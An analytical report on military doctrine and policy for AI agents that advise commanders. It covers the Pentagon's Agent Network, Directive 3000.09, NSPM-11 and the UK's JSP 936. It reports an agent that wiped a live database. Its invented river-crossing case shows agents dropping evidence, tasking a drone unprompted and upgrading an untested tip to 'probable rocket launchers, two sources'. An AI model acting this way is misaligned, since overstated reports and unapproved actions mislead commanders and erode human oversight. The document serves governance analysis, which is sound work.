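# Military doctrine for AI agents that inform commanders' decisions

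## What are decision-support agents, and what is doctrine for?

A military commander usually relies on a staff to gather reports, judge which of them matter and work out what the force could do. The commander then chooses. The US armed forces now give parts of the staff's work to AI agents. A decision-support agent is an AI agent whose output (an alert, estimate, plan or option) informs a human military decision and does not itself release a weapon. Doctrine is the body of officially approved principles and methods by which a force operates. Doctrine for these agents matters in the headquarters, where an officer who receives an agent's recommendation needs to know how much weight to give it, who has checked it and what to do if it looks wrong.

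### Agents, chatbots, algorithms and weapons

An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, memory and a planning loop, so that it can carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. Nichols (2026) defines agents the same way in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describing the model itself as a set of learned numbers. Tools let the model act outside the conversation, such as by querying a database or running a simulation. Memory carries results from one step to the next. In the planning loop, the model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

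Suppose a planner asks which bridges in a sector can carry a 60-ton tank. A chatbot answers from its training data and whatever the planner has pasted in. An agent could query the engineers' database, find that four bridges have no load rating, search for recent imagery of them, estimate their ratings and return a complete table. The table is more useful than the chatbot's answer but harder to check, because the four estimates are in the same column as the measured figures. Agents can also do damage directly. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who described a company whose agent wiped a live database.

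A fixed algorithm, such as a program that computes the shortest route for a convoy, follows steps its programmers wrote, and testers can specify in advance what it should do with a given input. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and may take different paths on two runs of the same question. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support agent sends its output to a person. The same model could be used in both, though, and only one human decision separates an agent that proposes targets from an autonomous weapon.

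Officials describe that human decision with two standard phrases. With a human *in the loop*, a person must start or approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the system starts actions and a person monitors and can stop them. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said all of its agents' work has a human in the loop for now, while the headquarters works out week by week what agents may do alone. Some suppliers want commanders to move from "in" to "on" the loop. That move is a main theme of the case for agents in Tadross and Jonker's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026), written for Scale AI, which is developing planning agents for the Pentagon.

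Both phrases suit weapons better than advice, because a commander may approve every action without having had any part in the many small choices that produced the advice.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) announced Agent Network, a project to use agents in battle management, decision support and targeting. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" under the department's January 2026 AI strategy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it in partnership with three regional headquarters (Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command). The launch statement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names Palantir and Lumbra as suppliers. Palantir provides the command-and-control software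 beneath the Maven Smart System, the military's digital mission-control platform. Lumbra, a newer firm led by veterans and former intelligence staff, provides software that coordinates agents.

According to the statement, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into clearly presented options for commanders "within seconds". Lisbeth Perez, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, adds that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action, and that officials want one common network so that units don't each have to build their own tools. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) says the aim is to embed agents in command systems such as Maven. Much of this is still only planned. CDAO's *Organization* page describes a phased approach that starts with an agent framework, with the initial targeting agents to follow within the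 first year.

The launch statement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This settles who gives the final order but leaves open how much of the choice the software has made by then. The project's scope is wide. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as decision support "from campaign planning through execution". Each pace-setting project, the guide adds, has a single accountable leader who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer. The department has therefore made someone responsible for delivering the software, which is a narrower duty than answering for its advice.

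### Seven steps from mission to order

Where an agent could fit depends on how a staff plans. US Army staffs use the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process* reproduces the Army's definition of MDMP as an iterative method for understanding a situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one possible plan for the mission. The seven steps have hardly changed since the Army printed them on the cover of *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual it has long since replaced.

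1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from the headquarters above, and the staff collects maps, data and its current estimates; an agent could assemble these and draft the first warning to subordinate units.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff works out what the order demands, what the enemy and the ground allow and what it does not know; Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's staff college in which agents drafted estimates for this step.
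3. **Course of action development.** The staff invents several ways to do the job; Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates such plans.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff wargames each plan against the enemy's likely replies, and a language model can help to play out the moves, as in the staff-college experiment in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026).
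5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff scores the surviving plans against agreed criteria; an agent could fill in the scores and add them up.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work; an agent could prepare the briefing and answer questions about it.
7. **Orders production.** The staff turns the choice into a written order with its annexes, which an agent could draft and check for contradictions.

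Decision-support agents are attractive mostly because they could save time. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army lessons-learned handbook, records that units short of planning time often skip steps, both in training and on real operations. A later handbook, the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, again aims to reverse bad trends that trainers had seen in exercises. An agent that drafts an estimate in minutes might let a tired staff complete steps it would otherwise skip.

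Army doctrine already divides this labour between people. A Modern War Institute article on one unit's training rotation cites the Army's planning manual, which says that the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. The commander frames the problem, sets the approach and accepts risk, while the staff runs estimates, compares options and writes the products. The article argues that AI belongs on the staff's side. But staff work also shapes the decision, because at step six of the planning process the commander chooses among the options left after steps two to five.

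### One report, from feed to screen

An invented case shows how this happens. A brigade is due to cross a river at dawn. At 02:10 a villager tells a patrol that several trucks have driven into a quarry near the crossing. The patrol reports that the trucks "may" be carrying rockets and grades the source as untested. Its message is one of about 600 that enter the headquarters feed that night.

A watch agent scores every message against the commander's stated priorities and passes on the top 20. The patrol's report gets through because it mentions rockets near the crossing. An aid group has also written that families are sheltering in the quarry buildings, but the agent drops its message because it fails to match the quarry's local name to the map. Nobody in the headquarters learns that the message existed. Similar filters are in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran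 war, official says* (2026), relaying an interview by DefenseScoop, describes a tool at US Transportation Command that collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's mission.

A second agent looks for confirmation by sending a drone over the quarry, much as Tadross and Jonker propose that a crude sensor's alert should automatically cue a better one. The drone films long vehicles under netting. Because the agent was searching for rocket launchers, it compares the film with pictures of launchers and never checks whether the vehicles are logging trucks. In its summary, the agent changes "may be carrying rockets", which came from an untested source, to the more certain "probable rocket launchers, two sources".

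A planning agent then drafts five options and keeps three: shell the quarry, keep the drone overhead, or move the crossing downstream. It rejects a delay because the order sets a fixed hour, and a foot patrol because no unit is close enough. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a human planner might have called higher headquarters to ask whether the hour was really fixed.

A final agent ranks the three options. It scores each out of ten for speed, civilian safety and low cost to the brigade, then takes a weighted average. One criterion counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

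| Option | Speed | Civilian safety | Low cost | Total if speed counts half | Total if civilian safety counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell the quarry | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.00 | 5.75 |
| Keep watching | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| Move the crossing | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

The quarry is the same in the last two columns. Which option comes first depends on the weights, which somebody chose, perhaps a contractor months earlier. In this headquarters, speed counts for half the score. At 02:14 the commander's screen shows probable rocket launchers, a recommendation to shell them, and two alternatives in smaller type. The commander approves the recommendation, so a spokesman could truthfully report that a human made the decision.

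The commander could have rejected the advice, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, makes that less likely. In this case, the screen never showed the contrary evidence. An agent's good record offers less protection than it seems to, because agents' abilities are uneven. Nichols cites test results in which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The decimal places are another problem. Gallitelli warns planners against relying too heavily on quantitative measures and recalls Robert McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam.

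Human staffs also filter, frame and rank information, and their commanders don't read all 600 messages either. But a commander can ask the intelligence officer why a report was left out, and both have learned doctrine, the shared method for handling reports.

### Doctrine, policy, law and technique

The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines Army doctrine as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols, for conducting operations. It adds that doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page similarly describes joint doctrine, which covers the services working together, as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations. An officer with a good reason may therefore depart from doctrine.

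Unlike doctrine, law and policy bind commanders whatever their own judgment. Law comes from legislatures and treaties. Policy comes from political or departmental leaders, who state what they require, allow or forbid, sometimes in a short memo. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it standing and stable funding. After a decision like that, a watch officer still needs a method for checking the system's alerts.

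The Secretary of the Army approves Army doctrine, acting through an administrative assistant who authenticates each publication. Federal law makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for joint doctrine. The Army arranges its manuals in tiers, from principles at the top to techniques at the bottom, so that it can revise techniques without changing the principles.

Tactics, techniques and procedures are the detailed working methods under those principles. A tactic arranges forces in relation to each other and to the enemy. A technique is a way of doing a task that leaves room for adjustment. A procedure is a fixed series of steps that soldiers follow the same way every time, such as the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation. Units also write their own methods and often call them techniques, but according to the U.S. Army primer, a local practice becomes a technique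 only when the Army authenticates it as doctrine.

Each of the four levels would cover a different aspect of using an agent that drafts intelligence estimates. Law governs what the force may do to the people an estimate describes. A policy could determine whether the agent may handle classified data or support targeting. Doctrine would make a staff member responsible for the estimate and define what the commander may assume about it. A procedure would list the checks the duty analyst makes before forwarding it.

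A force that has the agent but lacks the last two can still use it, perhaps well. The first thing it loses is a shared vocabulary. The U.S. Army primer points out that a commander who orders a zone reconnaissance need not spell out everything the task entails, because every soldier has learned it. Without agreed terms for agents, one headquarters may stamp an estimate "verified" when an analyst has read the underlying reports, while another may use the same stamp when a second agent has agreed with the first. A commander who receives both estimates cannot tell from the stamp which check was done.

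Roles also become less predictable. An officer who joins an unfamiliar headquarters knows roughly what its intelligence section does, because these sections follow common manuals, but could not guess who monitors the filtering agent or who may change the ranking weights.

Without doctrine, trainers and inspectors have no standard for how agents should be used. Army schools base much of their teaching on doctrine, and an inspector can hardly fault a unit for misusing an agent if nobody has written down the proper use. This is already a practical problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network program told Defense One that there is enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

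There is a reasonable case for waiting to write doctrine on agents. Doctrine is supposed to record what works, and the U.S. Army primer warns that adopting unproven ideas hastily can disrupt a force and cause operations to fail. The Army treats untested ideas as concepts, which usually look 5 to 15 years ahead and which units on operations do not use. Agents don't fit easily into either category, because units are already using them but the Army has little of the accumulated experience from which it normally writes its manuals.

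## What do US doctrine and policy already say?

The US government has written a good deal about military AI, mostly about weapons, purchasing and the speed of adoption. An officer deciding how to use an agent's estimate has to piece together guidance from documents with very different levels of authority. Acts of Congress and presidential orders have the most, followed by Pentagon directives, then departmental memos, whose force varies, and then doctrine.

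### The defense authorization acts

Congress sets policy for the armed forces each year in a defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026, now in force, contains numerous safety provisions alongside measures to speed up AI, according to Lawfare. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* states that each report must describe the weapons, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected length. This requirement helps Congress oversee weapons but does not help a planning staff.

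Section 1533 comes closer, because it covers how the department assesses its AI. The Institute for Law & AI describes a standard framework for assessing models already in use, with department-wide guidelines for buying later ones. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the section, expects the results to become "essential institutional guardrails". They might, but a framework for models would examine only part of an agent. The watch agent at the river crossing could not match a local place name to the map, and a good score for its underlying model would not have revealed that.

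The same act creates a steering committee under the secretary of defense to study where advanced AI is heading. The committee focuses on developments years away rather than on the daily work of a brigade headquarters.

The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require systems to let human operators supervise them, intervene and fall back on manual control. Systems would also have to record target-selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a headquarters, the record-keeping matters most. If this requirement applied to targeting agents, the brigade's staff would have to be able to show afterwards why shelling the quarry ranked first and which weights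 produced that ranking. The draft focuses on the use of force, though, so it would probably not cover an agent that plans fuel deliveries.

Liang also points out that the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one House subcommittee wanted controls on software that influences decisions about force, including systems for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendation. That wording would cover most targeting agents and many planning agents.

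Congress still appeared to be negotiating the act in early December 2026, so these clauses are not yet law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a Pentagon memo of 3 December describes plans for further work with Congress on powers for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate draft would make a command for robotics and autonomous systems responsible for developing doctrine. It is unclear whether that command's remit would include software used in a headquarters.

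### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It gives orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments, and it rescinds the Biden administration's equivalent, National Security Memorandum 25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. NSPM-11's text supports that description, although it contains more on testing than the description suggests.

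The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) arranges its policy under four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies are to clear away barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they are to take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to its intended use.
- **Assurance:** whatever they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no supplier may be able to disable it or secretly alter it.
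- **Accountability:** they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for compliance.

Assurance covers all AI that the agencies adopt, including agents that only advise. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Testers can apply that definition to a tool that reads bridge ratings, because someone can measure the bridge. It is much harder to apply to a recommended course of action, because a staff seldom learns whether the plan it rejected would have worked better, and two competent planners may disagree about what "as required" means. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed, is easier to apply to staff work, though someone would still have to decide who does the monitoring.

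The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability, and the pillar does make commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations it covers concern speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not establish who is accountable for a misread quarry.

The memorandum's wording is far removed from the work of a staff. The word "agents" occurs only once, in the closing legal boilerplate, where it means people who act for the government. The glossary defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures and data leaks, but the rest of the public text never uses the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

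The memorandum leaves most of the detail to later documents. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must then review every year. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had the same deadline to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The work due by 3 October included a training curriculum, baseline security practices and standard methods of testing and evaluation.

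For advisory agents, the governance policy, the curriculum and the test methods could matter more than the weapons directive, since they apply whether or not a weapon is involved. They may also be hard for outsiders to see. The White House asks for test methods "at appropriate classification levels" and provides for publication only "where appropriate".

### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends

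Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds the whole department. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

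The directive mostly does not cover software that only makes recommendations. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and unguided munitions. In the river-crossing case, the agents that filter, plan and rank are not weapons, the drone over the quarry is unarmed, and ordinary artillery shells are unguided. The brigade could therefore go from a villager's tip to an artillery strike without using anything the directive plainly covers.

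The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers some of the software that informs decisions to strike. Such a weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the Department of Defense includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, cue them to the operator or prioritize selected targets. Software that does those jobs as part of a weapon therefore comes under the directive. The same software in a headquarters probably does not if it sends its list to a commander, who then orders a strike by a separate aircraft. The directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary of military terms, and in practice a good deal would depend on how closely engineers had joined the software to the weapon.

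Under the rule, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. An operator who accepts the top item on an agent's list meets that test on paper, however the agent produced the list. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) also reports testimony from Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics. Chapa wanted policymakers to look beyond the degree of autonomy and ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular operational environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. These questions are as useful for assessing an agent's estimate as they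 are for assessing a weapon.

The directive sets demanding requirements for the systems it covers, and these suggest what a rule for advisory agents might contain. The operator's screen must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Operators must have procedures for switching functions on and off, and the data sources must be auditable. The services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and techniques. They must also watch for changes in the system's design or operating environment that require new tests.

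Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The second review verifies, among other things, that adequate doctrine and training already exist. The Pentagon therefore has a precedent for requiring doctrine before it fields a system, but the directive has no equivalent requirement for agents that advise.

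CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that targeting software, including the parts that fuse sensor feeds and select targets, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. It would follow the new definition with changes to regulation, doctrine and training. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update of the existing terms.

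The case for a wider rule is that a bad target list can kill the same people whether or not the software is inside a weapon. But it is hard to decide which tools the rule should cover. Weather forecasts also influence decisions about force, and a directive that required combat-realistic tests of every such tool would halt a lot of useful work or become a form-filling exercise. A rule limited to agents that nominate or rank targets would be easier to administer, but it would leave out a planning agent that discards an option without telling the commander, which can shape the commander's choice just as much.

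There is no public sign that the Pentagon has updated its 2023 directive, as NSPM-11 required it to do by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* had put this relatively obscure directive at the centre of the argument over military AI. Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) had warned that a revision might radically change the American approach. Yet thirteen days after the deadline, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. The Pentagon posts the directive on a public website, so the lack of a successor there or in the press suggests that it missed the deadline. It could, however, have issued one without telling the public, as it did when it changed its targeting doctrine last spring. For now, the 2023 text is the one to work from.

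### The January strategy and the responsible-AI memos

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the department's AI strategy in January 2026. Its aim is an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy calls for redesigning military workflows and operational concepts around current AI, according to Military Times.

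This strategy has real force because its seven pace-setting projects, including Agent Network, come with funding and monthly reporting. It also explains much of the pressure on doctrine, since a unit ordered to rebuild its staff work around agents can't wait several years for a manual. But a strategy like this determines only what the department will build and how fast.

Critics think the strategy loosens restraint. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that the January memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The directive still contains that requirement, and reporters were still citing it in September, so the claim overstates the change in the rules, though it may be a fairer description of where policy is heading. In a September letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe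 of US military AI failures*, three Democratic senators complained that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles to adoption. Hegseth also ordered in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang takes to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

Older memos say more about how to use AI with care. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI, and the Department of Defense reproduces them in the weapons directive. The principles themselves speak of AI capabilities in general, so they extend to agents that the directive leaves out:

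- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
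- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A conscientious officer could make some use of this list. The officer could reasonably cite "well-defined uses" to object to an agent that was built to summarise cables and now ranks targets. The traceable principle would support a request to see what the watch agent had discarded. But the list does not specify who makes these checks, at what point in the planning process, or how much checking is enough when the crossing is four hours away.

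A 2021 memo turned the principles into six tenets for responsible AI, emphasizing oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring". In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a review of how the department follows them. KJZZ reports that the GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 of more than 300 AI projects. The sample included tools for processing surveillance, improving tactical decisions and identifying targets.

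Most of the projects had at least begun to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after its release. Ten officials are too few to show how common these problems are across the department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring are still a bad sign for advisory agents, whose mistakes are harder to notice than a weapon's.

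Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "it's not a department instruction". The Pentagon has signalled that programs should follow them but has not ordered them to. The division that teaches the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

### Targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting in April 2026. Joint targeting is how US forces from several services choose targets and match them with means of attack, so this doctrine is closer to the work of Agent Network than any document above. The revised text is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News saw the text, and its account, carried by NDTV, is the main public source. The newest public edition dates from 2018, although the Pentagon also revised the doctrine in September 2024.

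A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates a move to human on the loop, or "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

It is unclear what a commander should do with the chapter's forecast. The more natural reading is that it predicts a change and authorises nothing yet, but a commander could take a forecast in a doctrine publication as permission. A Pentagon official supported the more natural reading in a statement to Bloomberg, promising that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

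However, the word "critical" is open to interpretation. At the river crossing, one agent drops a message and another sends a drone to the quarry. Both agents act without human involvement, and many officers would not call either action critical.

The publication does say that commanders must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automated targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. It also makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tool they use. These principles are sound, but they are not specific to language models. A staff cannot act on the warning about "over-reliance" without a way to measure it, and someone who approves the agent's summary without questioning it has still provided some human oversight.

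According to another passage, AI will compare data from several platforms to corroborate what a force has collected. That could be valuable. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public maps might flag anomalies for a person to review, which is clearly relevant after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But agreement between sources means little unless they are independent, and in the quarry case the "second source" was a drone flight that the agent had ordered. A useful rule would define for staffs what counts as corroboration when the software comparing the data also chose where to look.

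The doctrine acknowledges that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but according to NDTV, it introduces none. The principles of 2020 are available, though their phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is probably too vague to meet that standard.

The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm, but the organisations needed to support that work have been weakened. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the department's civilian-harm program had lost or reassigned personnel, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Even if doctrine directs a targeting staff to learn from past harm, the staff needs someone to collect the cases.

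### The Air Force's doctrine note

The Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 8 April 2025 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, download page, 2025). It is the service's first doctrine note devoted entirely to AI, according to *U.S. Air Force Issues First Doctrine Note on AI* (Werner, 2025). The note came out more than a year before the Pentagon launched Agent Network.

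The U.S. Air Force announcement *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* presents the doctrine note as a reference for operational and strategic planning. The note aims to give airmen a basic understanding of what AI can do, where it falls short and what to consider before using it. It covers air superiority as well as areas of staff work such as intelligence, logistics, and command and control. The announcement's two examples, though, are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters and tools that predict when equipment will need maintenance, neither of which resembles an agent that drafts a commander's options.

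The note's most practical part is an appendix that helps airmen assess whether and how to apply AI in their own mission area. A squadron officer could use this checklist right away to assess an agent that a colleague built over a weekend. The note also lists problems that directly affect AI advice, including biased data, cybersecurity and a shortage of people who understand AI.

The U.S. Air Force presents its doctrine note on AI as an early step, calling it a "doctrinal bridge" between current policy and operational needs that are still emerging. CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025) reports that the note highlights gaps in existing guidance and passes on emerging good practice, drawing on joint policy, public law, academic research and expert opinion.

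A doctrine note can spread a common vocabulary and raise good questions while the service is still learning. It cannot require a wing commander to log an agent's recommendations or forbid an intelligence section to forward an unchecked estimate, which would take an order or an instruction. The note is also one service's work, so a joint headquarters where Air Force, Army and Navy officers share an agent cannot assume that all of them have read it.

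### What a staff officer could look up

Much of the officer's guidance will come from rules that the services wrote for people. An officer can reasonably extend the Army's division of labour between commander and staff to agents, so that whoever would have written the estimate is responsible for the agent's draft and has to be able to defend it. That works well for authorship, but less well for matters with no human parallel, such as a supplier's overnight update that changes how the agent ranks its options.

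The documents answer four working questions as follows. The Senate draft is not law, and Directive 3000.09 applies only when the agent is part of a weapon.

| Document | Who may task an agent? | What must people check? | What must they record? | What happens when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | No answer | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, by methods left to later documents | Left to a later governance policy | Someone must be able to take corrective action; no procedure |
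| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators, within the system's approval and doctrine | Performance in realistic conditions, and again after changes | System data after fielding, as the test director requires | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Ethical principles of 2020, as the Department of Defense reproduces them | No named role; users exercise judgment and care | Safety and effectiveness within defined uses | Methods and data sources open to audit | People can disengage or deactivate the system |
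| Joint targeting revision of April 2026, as NDTV carried it | Commanders own priorities, effects and timing | AI output, under human oversight; no public standard | Not public | Not public |
| U.S. Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 | Appendix helps airmen decide whether to use AI | Names data bias and cybersecurity as concerns | Cannot impose a duty | Cannot impose a duty |
| Senate draft for 2027, as Liang describes it | Human operators must supervise | Performance against adaptive enemies | Target-selection data and logic; failures and near misses | Means to intervene, stop the system and take manual control |

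US doctrine and policy answer the first question least well. Neither the memorandum nor the directive settles whether one agent may task another, or on whose authority. At the river crossing, one agent's choice of message prompted another to give the order to send a drone.

The answers on failure have a different weakness because they come from weapons policy. Switching off a weapon usually makes it safer, but a headquarters that switches off its filtering agent at 02:10 still has about 600 messages to read before a crossing at dawn.

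## What have other armed forces and alliances written?

Britain has published rules covering AI that only advises, which the American weapons directive mostly leaves out. NATO has general principles and a new command system. China has a large military literature but keeps its staff regulations secret. Forty-five states have endorsed an international declaration with a paragraph on decision support. Useful points of comparison are whether these texts cover advice as well as weapons, name who is responsible, require training or testing, and set out how a staff should work.

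### The United Kingdom's rules on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is policy rather than doctrine. It binds everyone in British defence who develops or uses AI. It covers tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics, so it applies to an agent that drafts a brigade's options. The ministry exempts search engines and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, provided that the material they produce carries little risk. That condition needs watching because the risk can rise without anyone installing new software, for example when staff who use an office assistant to tidy meeting notes start using it to shorten intelligence summaries.

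The ministry recognises that a system's errors may be more subtle when it produces information instead of movement, and that a believable but false answer from a language model may mislead an operator into a poor decision. The answer "Probable rocket launchers, two sources" was an example of this.

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. For an agent's advice, these divide roughly as follows.

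| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Documents and images state that AI helped to produce them | For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk can see how developers built and tested the AI |
| Sources | Developers record where the AI's data came from | Where AI gives advice, staff identify alternative sources and their provenance |
| Testing | Testers cover the intended conditions, including edge cases, and test again after updates | Testers show evidence that their tests were sufficient |
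| Use | Staff monitor the AI's performance | An expert checks output that supports important or risky decisions |
| Training | Staff receive training and supervision until they are competent | Training planners consider how far users should trust the system in different conditions |

The checks most likely to have helped the brigade at the river are only recommended. An expert who opened the patrol's message would have found the word "may", and a planner who traced each source would have noticed that an agent had ordered the drone flight. The commander would have learned from the compulsory label only that AI had helped with the estimate. In a headquarters where AI helps with every estimate, people would probably soon stop reading the label.

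In JSP 936, the British rules on responsibility are clearest for senior posts. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have proper assurance. The Ministry of Defence reports that all of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board sends a yearly statement to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That official or, in exceptional cases, a minister decides on the uses with the gravest ethical risks. For every agreed use, someone must also set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The ministry doesn't prescribe the more junior roles because its organisations vary so much. A British brigade could therefore find out who vouches for its planning agent, but JSP 936 doesn't specify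 which captain monitors the message filter overnight.

The ministry also requires developers to consider failures that cascade from one connected system to another. The brigade's agents illustrate this risk, since each treated the previous one's output as fact. Directive 3000.09 calls for clear procedures for switching functions off. The British ministry also wants people to rehearse what they would do next, so training has to include cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working", in which they practise returning to older methods.

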